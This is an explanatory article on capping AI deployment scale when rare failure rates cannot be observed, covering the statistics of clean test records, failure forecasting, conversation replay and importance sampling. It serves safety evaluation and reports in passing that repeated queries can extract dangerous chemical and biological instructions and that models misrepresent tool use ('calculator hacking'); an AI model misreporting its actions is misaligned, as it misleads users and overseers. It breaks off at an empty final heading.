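# Setting numeric limits on the deployment of AI systems when rare failure rates are unknown

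## What a limit on deployment scale does

A limit on deployment scale is a maximum that a developer or regulator sets on the use of an AI system, such as a number of users or of requests per day. The reason for a limit is that developers test a language model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily (Jones, Tong et al., *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). A failure that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in testing but will occur thousands of times a day in deployment.

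Safety training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Newly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, which developers then make improbable with further training and guardrails. Improbable outputs can still happen, and in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect that events nobody saw during development will become prominent once a model is widely used. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of research on ChatGPT's users. That is about 29,000 messages a second, so a test of 10,000 queries equals about a third of a second of traffic.

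### Exposure, failure rate and severity

Exposure (N) is the amount of use in which a failure could occur. The right unit depends on the failure. It could be the query for a chatbot that might give out dangerous instructions, or the user-week (one person using the system for one week) for harm that builds up in one person over many conversations. The failure rate (p) is the probability of a specified failure per unit of exposure. Severity is the amount of harm one such failure does.

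A cap is a numeric limit on exposure, users or running copies. A ramp is a planned sequence of rising caps, for example 10,000 users in the first month, 100,000 in the second and a million in the third.

The expected number of failures is simply Np. The chance of seeing at least one takes an extra step. One query passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If every query has the same p and the outcomes are independent, all N of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

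1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

The approximation is very good when p is small. Here is what the two formulas give for a failure rate of one in a million, with the time ChatGPT's users needed in mid-2025 to send that many messages:

| Queries (N) | Expected failures (Np) | Chance of at least one | Time at 29,000 messages a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% | a third of a second |
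| 1 million | 1 | about 63% | about 35 seconds |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% | under 10 hours |

A developer who tests this system on 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. At a million queries, the expected number of failures is one, but there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. At a billion, the chance of no failures is about one in 10^434.

Solving the same formula for N gives a cap on the number of queries. To keep the chance of any failure at 1%, N has to stay near 0.01/p, or about 10,000 queries for this system. Releasing it for a billion queries at the same 1% risk would require a failure rate of about one in a hundred billion. Calculating the cap requires knowing p, but a test without failures only puts an upper limit on it.

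Real queries differ in risk. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a model's randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If query i has probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the queries. When the probabilities are equal, this is the formula above. Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk often sits in the few queries with the largest elicitation probabilities, so the average p can be far from the probability of almost every actual query. The expected number of failures is still N times the average. A test can also mislead because its queries differ from what people really ask, but scale alone is enough to produce the numbers in the table.

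Which failures deserve attention depends on their severity as well as their frequency. Suppose one kind of failure costs $10 and happens once in a thousand queries, and another costs $1 billion and happens once in a billion. Over a million queries, the $10 failure happens about 1,000 times and costs $10,000 in total. The $1 billion failure has an expected cost of $1 million, a hundred times more, but it never happens in about 999 out of 1,000 such deployments, so judging the system by its visible failures would usually miss the larger risk.

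### A small rate among 800 million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 560,000 people a week, which The Decoder also calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The share of weekly users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent was 0.15%, or roughly 1.2 million people.

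A one-week beta test with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an even chance of including nobody from the 0.07% group. If the rate stays the same, the number of people in that group grows with the service. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.07% of them would be 840,000 people.

These figures count people who showed signs of distress, whatever the cause and however well the chatbot answered, so they are not failure rates. In the terms above, the 560,000 are exposure, meaning user-weeks in which one particular failure, a harmful reply to someone in a mental health crisis, could occur. The company's test scores don't give the failure rate within that group. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 model complied with the desired behaviour 92% of the time, against 27% for the previous version. The remaining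 8% can't be multiplied by 560,000 to estimate failures, because the testers picked those conversations for being likely to go wrong, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The prevalence figures are also uncertain, because false alarms can make up much of the count when the event is this rare. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 ordinary messages will produce about as many false alarms as true hits. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Experts also don't always agree on what counts as a failure. Clinicians rating the chatbot's replies reached the same verdict 71–77% of the time, so any value of p for this kind of harm depends on whose ratings are used.

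### What a cap can apply to

The most familiar cap is on the number of users. It bounds how many people can be harmed through their own conversations and how many people with bad intentions have access. It doesn't keep exposure constant, because people's habits change. People use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). If a developer freezes the user list at launch and the average user later sends 50% more messages a day, daily exposure rises by 50% under the same cap.

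Limiting queries per user makes it harder to get around a model's refusals by repeating a request. Jones and colleagues found that a query which a model refuses almost every time can still yield useful instructions if someone repeats it often enough. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, twenty attempts give a 2% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give 63%. A quota of 20 a day therefore helps a good deal against a casual misuser, but someone with fifty accounts, or one account and fifty days, can still make a thousand attempts. A tight quota also cuts off very long conversations, which OpenAI calls a particularly challenging setting for its safety training. Chatbot subscription quotas already have these effects, whatever their purpose.

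If any single query might trigger the failure, a cap on total queries matches the formulas because it sets N directly. This works only when queries are roughly equally risky, which isn't the case with agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps). In September 2026 OpenAI launched an agent product called dots. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, describes a dot as having its own cloud computer and browser and working even when its user isn't watching. In one example from the report, a user phones the agent after hours because a competitor has released a rival product, and finds a revised launch plan ready the next morning. A cap on users or messages would count this as one user and one request, although the exposure is a whole night of actions on a computer.

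An agent that runs continuously for three weeks accumulates 504 hours of exposure, as much as 504 people using it for an hour each. A cap meant to limit the risk from such agents has to count hours of operation or actions taken.

A cap on simultaneous copies limits how much can go wrong at once. If every copy shares a flaw and some event triggers it everywhere, the damage before anyone reacts depends on how many copies were running when it happened. The cap also keeps the volume of activity within what human reviewers can follow. But it doesn't limit total running time. A thousand copies running around the clock accumulate 168,000 copy-hours in a week and 8.76 million in a year.

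A developer can also restrict the permitted tasks, usually without setting a numeric limit. An assistant that can draft a payment but cannot send it may make the same error just as often, but with far less severe consequences. If the risk is concentrated in a small class of queries, as Jones and colleagues often found, blocking that class can reduce p by more than any plausible cut in N would reduce exposure. However, the restriction has to cover the right class, and it doesn't limit the total volume of permitted use, so a developer would want to combine it with one of the numeric caps.

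### Recoverable and unrecoverable failures

How much a cap achieves depends on whether a failure is recoverable, meaning that the developer can stop the deployment afterward with the loss still bounded. After an unrecoverable failure, it is too late to bound the loss by stopping. A death that follows a bad reply is final for that person and their family, but it counts as recoverable in this sense if the developer can still withdraw or change the model before the same thing happens to others.

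For recoverable failures, the loss depends on how many occur before the developer notices and fixes the problem. If the failure rate is again one in a million and the fix takes a week from the start of deployment, about 17,500 failures occur at 2.5 billion queries a day, compared with about seven under a cap of one million queries a day. The developer with the cap still learns that the flaw exists, since the first failure will probably occur within a day or two. The fix lowers p, so the developer can then raise the cap without increasing the expected number of failures per day.

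OpenAI estimates that, in real traffic, its updated October 2025 model gave undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations 65% less often than the version of GPT-5 it had released on 15 August. A repair that effective would allow nearly three times the exposure for the same number of bad responses. But OpenAI made the repair when its service already had hundreds of millions of weekly users. A small initial cap might have revealed the same weakness while exposing fewer people to it, though the cap could not have been very small, because a thousand users would often have included nobody in crisis.

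This learning comes too late if the first failure is catastrophic. Jones and colleagues note that even a single failure can be catastrophic for high-stakes risks, and some of their experiments concern instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. If a model gives someone a workable recipe for a weapon and that person uses it, switching the model off afterwards doesn't undo the attack. For such risks, the chance of at least one failure is what matters, and a cap reduces that chance only by reducing N.

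If the rate of such a failure is one in a billion queries, a system that handles 2.5 billion queries a day has a 92% chance of failing this way on the first day. A cap of one million queries a day reduces that chance to 0.1%. But exposure accumulates under a constant cap, and days without a failure don't lower the failure rate, so the chance of at least one failure rises to 31% after a year and 97% after ten years.

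The delay can still be very valuable if people use it to lower p without waiting for the disaster, such as through laboratory tests or the study of near misses. A developer who only waits before raising the cap merely slows the rate at which it takes on the risk.

Besides lowering the odds of a failure, a cap on the number of copies running at once can keep some failures small enough to recover from. If one copy of an agent does something destructive inside one company's network, staff can shut it down and repair the damage. If a hundred thousand copies do the same thing in the same hour, there may not be enough people or working systems to respond.

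## What a record without failures shows

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100,000 queries and sees no failures of the kind it is looking for. The failure rate might be zero, but it might also be one in a million, since a system with that rate would produce no failures in 100,000 queries about 90% of the time. The rate is almost certainly not one in a thousand, because the chance of seeing no failures would then be about one in 10^43. A test without failures is therefore strong evidence against high failure rates, but it does little to distinguish between low ones.

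### The rule of three

Statisticians usually summarise such a record by the failure rate at which it would have been a 5% fluke. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent trials all pass, to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 100,000 queries without a failure, the bound is about one in 33,000. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

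The 95% means that if the true rate were above one in 33,000, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. It isn't the probability that the rate is below one in 33,000, which also depends on how likely each failure rate was before the test.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. After 60 operations without a death, a surgeon can only rule out a death rate above about 5%. Drug companies apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A trial of 3,000 patients in which the side effect never appears gives an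 upper bound of one in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million.

### From the bound to a cap

If p may be as high as 3/n, then N further queries bring up to 3N/n expected failures. The chance of any failure can't exceed the expected number, so a developer who wants to keep that chance below ε needs 3N/n ≤ ε, or

N ≤ εn/3.

With 100,000 tests without a failure and ε = 1%, the cap is 333 queries. The developer has to run 300 test queries for every query it allows in deployment.

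If the developer can accept ten expected failures, 3N/n = 10 and the same record supports a cap of about 333,000 queries. The thousandfold difference between the two caps comes entirely from the developer's tolerance for failure. A company whose chatbot occasionally misquotes a refund policy can use the larger cap. A failure that nobody can recover from requires the smaller one, which is tiny compared with real traffic. To support a 1% limit on the chance of failure over one day of 2.5 billion queries, the developer would need 750 billion tests without a failure, equal to 300 days of the service's entire traffic.

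### Predicting the next queries directly

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p before the test. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, each value of p gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, because that is how likely it made the record. The chance that m more trials also pass is the weighted average of (1 − p)^m:

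∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

After n = 100,000 tests without a failure, a system can handle at most m = 1,010 more queries with a 99% chance of no failure. For a 50% chance, m is n + 1, so the system could handle about another 100,000. Plans that expand use in stages build on this formula.

The Bayesian cap of 1,010 is three times the earlier 333, even though the two methods give nearly the same upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that with a uniform prior, the 95% bound is about 3/(n + 1). The caps differ because the first is calculated as if the failure rate equalled the upper bound, while the Bayesian cap averages over all possible values of p. That average is 1/(n + 2), about a third of 3/n. If the uniform prior is right, 333 queries carry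 a 0.33% chance of failure, so a developer who set the cap there to run a 1% risk has been more cautious than it intended.

Winkler and colleagues argue against this sort of hidden caution. They became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound, 3/13,000, as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that Casey had the disorder. Using the average rate from a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. The supposedly conservative bound therefore made the danger to the child look smaller. When a developer sets a deployment cap, a pessimistic p at least errs towards allowing fewer queries, at the expense of some use. But a developer who overestimates how often its misuse detector gives false alarms will take each alarm less seriously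 than it should.

The uniform prior gives even odds that the system fails more than half the time, which is absurd for any model a company is thinking of releasing. Statisticians have other priors meant to express ignorance, and the choice among them matters a lot when the data contain no failures, though it hardly matters when they contain plenty. Jeffreys' prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 1, would raise the cap from 1,010 to about 2,030 queries. The same 100,000 clean tests therefore give caps of 333, 1,010 or 2,030, depending on choices that have nothing to do with the model.

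### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

These differences are small compared with the gap between the reliability that people can demonstrate by testing and the reliability that some systems require. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discussed computers that control aircraft, trains and industrial plants, which can be required to have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge, and derived the continuous-time version of the formula above. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the software would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure.

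An observer who already trusts the software can accept a shorter test, but then nearly all of the observer's final confidence comes from that earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that needs a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing and has so far run for a thousand. In one of their examples, the observer's estimate of that chance reaches 50% only if it started at 46%, so the thousand hours of testing added four percentage points.

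They also considered whether other evidence could close the gap:

- **Debugging.** Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later fix improves the software less. In data from one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the clean running from before the fix counts for less.
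- **The developer's track record.** If ten earlier products built by the same method all met the requirement, the formula above, with a uniform prior, gives the next one a chance of 11/12. That leaves an 8% chance that it doesn't meet the requirement, even assuming that the new product really resembles the old ones.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion by calculating test durations in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). If software is to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

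Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around this problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer uses the majority's output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. If a shared weakness makes two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it, and the system would fail over 300 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect from independent versions. An AI developer who multiplies the failure rate of a model's refusals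 by that of a separate monitor is also assuming that the two fail independently.

The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, where they denied having set a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or 100,000, as some later writers had understood the 1993 argument to do. Faster computers had already made very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini added that the doubt then shifts to the test itself, for example to whether it reliably recognises wrong answers.

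That doubt is serious for language models. A bound of one in a billion requires three billion queries without a failure. Generating that many is feasible, since ChatGPT handled as many in about 29 hours in mid-2025, but a person or an automated grader has to judge every answer. If an automated grader misses half of the failures at random, the upper bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it misses a whole class of failures, even a very long record is no evidence about that class.

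### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to match it with 95% confidence. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

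This is the most favourable case, since one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the death rate equals the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Human drivers' reported injury rate is much higher, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough. A developer can therefore have good evidence about injuries long before it has any about deaths.

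The 400-year figure assumes a fleet of 100 cars, which can be disputed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Derek Jones (2025) called the figure "just silly". Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace, 275 million miles would take a little over five months.

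The arithmetic is right, but 100,000 cars on public roads are a deployment rather than a test before one, and the people around them bear the risk while the evidence comes in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledged that it could be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the vehicles were on the roads. A cap can limit how many people bear that risk at each point, but it also slows the collection of evidence.

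### What prior confidence adds

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. A company knows more about its cars than how far they have gone without killing anyone. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) worked out how much that knowledge could reduce the number of test miles needed. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, doesn't require an assessor to supply a whole prior distribution. The assessor states a goal for the failure rate and a prior confidence, θ, that the cars have met it.

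Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. The method takes the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. With a clean record, this worst prior has only two possible failure rates. Either the cars have just met the goal, g, or they are very slightly worse than the rate to be ruled out, p. A much worse car would probably have had an accident by now, so the barely unacceptable car is the hardest to exclude. After n clean miles, the odds that the cars are acceptable are

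θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − g)).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human fatality rate and g to a hundredth of it. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor with 90% prior confidence starts at 9 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. Starting from 10%, the cars need 476 million. The other two rows below come from the same formula:

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe |
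|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at 50% arrives almost exactly at Kalra and Paddock's figure. The last row is troubling because an assessor who starts with 95% confidence in the much stricter goal needs no road evidence at all. The numbers are also not quite comparable, because 95% in the table is the probability that the cars are acceptable, given the prior, while in Kalra and Paddock's calculation it means that an unacceptable car would pass at most 5% of the time.

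The same formula applies to the developer with 100,000 clean queries. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the failure rate meets a goal far below the bound, the 95% bound on p falls from one in 33,000 to about one in 134,000. With 10% confidence, it rises to one in 19,000. The assessor cannot establish a failure rate below the goal from any number of clean queries, because the assessor has not specified how the prior probability is spread below it.

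### Where the prior confidence comes from

The savings depend on having a good reason for the 90%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and starting with the fraction that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. The assessor would reduce that fraction somewhat to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it again after failure-free simulation.

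For cars, they place most of their hope in simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle when the main system does something dangerous. Engineers can't prove that a large machine-learning system is correct, but they may be able to verify a small conventional program that overrides it. However, Strigini warns in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that such a monitor is less likely to be perfect the more complex its environment is.

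The obvious objection is that θ is unsupported. Raising it from 10% to 90% cuts the required driving by 407 million miles, and the person choosing it may work for the company that wants to launch. The historical data that could determine the right value is often missing. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often software properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

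Defenders of conservative Bayesian inference argue that ordinary Bayesian methods rely on far more unsupported numbers, and hide them. The usual advice is to pick a standard mathematical curve for the prior, and in Strigini's words "the engineers are asked to pretend they know more than they do".

An example from Winkler and colleagues shows that a curve chosen for convenience can strongly affect a risk estimate. Doctors have given a new X-ray contrast agent to 167 patients without a serious reaction, while the old agent causes one in 0.15% of patients. Before seeing these results, the assessor asserts that the new agent's expected risk is also 0.15% and that there is a 95% chance its risk is below 0.75%. Fitting a standard curve to these assertions and adding the 167 patients lowers the expected risk to 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's. Yet even with the old agent, there is a 78%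 chance that 167 patients would all avoid a reaction. Most of the reduction comes from the shape of the curve, which implies an even chance that the risk is below about one in 700 million, something the assessor never asserted.

Taking the worst prior consistent with the stated beliefs removes this kind of accidental optimism, but it can't correct an overstated θ. If an assessor claims 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, the justified confidence after 69 million failure-free miles is 68%, not 95%. Strigini accepts this dependence, writing in the exchange with Jones that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can have beforehand. The method does give critics a single visible number to dispute.

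For AI systems, that number is easiest to defend where ordinary software keeps the model from causing harm. For the assistant that drafts payments but can't send them, an assessor can examine the program that blocks sending and any ways around it. The number is harder to defend for harmful advice, because another model often has to judge whether the text is dangerous, and that model's failure rate is also uncertain. A developer claiming 90% confidence there would need to know how many earlier models with similar test results and safeguards proved safe over long use.

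## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

Developers can use a language model's probabilities to estimate failure rates too low to show up in a test. The model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone with access to the probabilities can calculate how likely a bad answer was, even when the model gave a good one. The estimated failure rates can be badly wrong, though, and any error in them causes an error in the deployment cap.

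### Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

In the method Jones and colleagues published in February 2025, the developer first measures the elicitation probability of every query in a test set. The developer can sample many answers to each query or, with much less computation, calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer. A deployment with a million queries will probably include some that are riskier than any in a test of a thousand, and the method forecasts how much riskier they will be.

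Each elicitation probability p becomes a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, and one in a hundred gives −1.53. The reason for taking logarithms twice comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions those values follow one of three standard curves. If it is the one known as the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, falls along a straight line at high scores:

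log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The highest score among n queries should be near the value that one query in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting ψₙ back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest has one in a million. Going from the riskiest 1 in 100 queries to the riskiest 1 in 1,000 then shrinks the exponent of the probability by a third, from −6 to −4. If we extend a line through these two points, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast for the riskiest query is then about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries, 1 in 60 among 100,000 and 1 in 15 among a million.

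Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of the n queries once.

The cap depends on which measure of risk the developer uses. In the example, the forecast for the riskiest query reaches 1% at about 51,000 queries, so a developer who won't accept any query that produces a failure 1% of the time would set the cap there. Keeping the aggregate risk below 1% gives a cap of about 7,600 queries. If the developer had only counted failures in the same 1,000-query test and found none, the rule of three would have given a cap of three queries.

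At 1,000 queries a day, 7,600 queries would last just over a week. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method this way, to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk.

Nearly all of the gain depends on the line continuing straight, because about nine tenths of the aggregate risk in the example comes from queries riskier than any of the 1,000 in the test.

To test the line's predictions, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast the score of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores.

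The forecasts were less accurate than that suggests, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20.

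In most of these experiments the "failure" was one fixed harmful sentence, because computing its probability takes a single pass through the model. But a model can convey the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query was only about a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities had to be high enough to measure with a few hundred samples per query.

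The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, which would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model's refusals. The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT traffic takes more than six. Jones and colleagues think this requires only slightly more extrapolation. In one of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and increasingly so at longer range. Such errors would make a cap too small rather than too large, but nobody has checked the forecasts at a billion queries.

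### Replaying old conversations with the new model

Queries that a language model wrote to extract dangerous recipes can't show how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a more direct approach. The company takes recent conversations with its current model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. The share of bad replies is an estimate of p for ordinary use.

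In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the full results for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. Another model graded the replies. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI.

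The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the 20 behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any method that gets the common ones roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with assuming that each behaviour would be as common as with the previous model. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A developer most needs forecasts for behaviours like these, because the old rates it already knows no longer hold.

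The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been a closer estimate.

Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They separated this cause from changes in what users ask by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They calculate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 without the software differences. They say they have since corrected the main suspected cause, so later forecasts may be better. The GPT-5.4 forecasts also weren't strictly made before release, because the researchers improved their software after the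 launch, though they finalized the predictions before looking at the outcomes.

Replay can't find failures too rare to appear in the sample. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and calculated how common a new kind would have to be for them to be confident of finding it. They assumed that their search would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing any below 5%, each must have less than a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of 20, or a rate of one in 35,000 conversations (0.00286%).

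A behaviour just below this threshold could occur about 71,000 times a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume. OpenAI says it can measure the rates of known behaviours before release down to about one in 200,000 messages, which is still 12,500 a day. It recommends using replay alongside tests that target rare and severe failures.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, a separate model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

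Regulators and outside auditors usually have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outsider can make a rough forecast this way, but would need a wider margin to set a cap from it.

### Sampling from a deliberately less safe model

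Importance sampling can measure much rarer failures for a given query. It involves sampling from a model that fails often, then correcting for the increased chance of failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make such a model in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by adding a "steering" vector to the original model's internal activations. They find the vector by comparing the activations for harmful and harmless examples.

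Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the steered model gives it once in ten. Each time the reply appears in a sample from the steered model, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 samples it will appear about 50 times, for a total of 0.05 failures, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would have had a 95% chance of never producing the reply.

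In general, with k sampled replies x₁, …, x_k to a query, the estimated failure rate is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of the reply under the original and steered models. The average over many repetitions equals the true rate, provided that the steered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. If it produces some of them only very rarely, a single estimate will usually miss them and come out too low.

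Angell and colleagues tested this on five open-weight models with 313 harmful requests. They could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Failure rates this low matter even for models that look safe in ordinary tests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most probable words. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

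A developer can't just multiply one of these rates by the number of users, because small changes of wording can greatly change the rate. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to trick Llama, and one version had a 28% chance. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with high estimates quickly produced harmful replies, though it could not have confirmed the estimate for the original question.

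If one user in a thousand chose the risky wording, the average failure rate would be at least 2.8 in 10,000, however safe the other wordings were. A cap must therefore be based on the average rate over the queries people will actually send. Evaluators can calculate this average by estimating the rate for each query with importance sampling and weighting it by how often the query appears in past conversations.

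It can also improve the extrapolation described earlier, which mostly relied on the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 7,725 reworded requests, took 30% of them as a test set and predicted the chance that the worst request among the rest would exceed various levels of risk. The predictions were close.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't apply it to most commercial models. The tests covered single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

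### Newer estimators and where they fail

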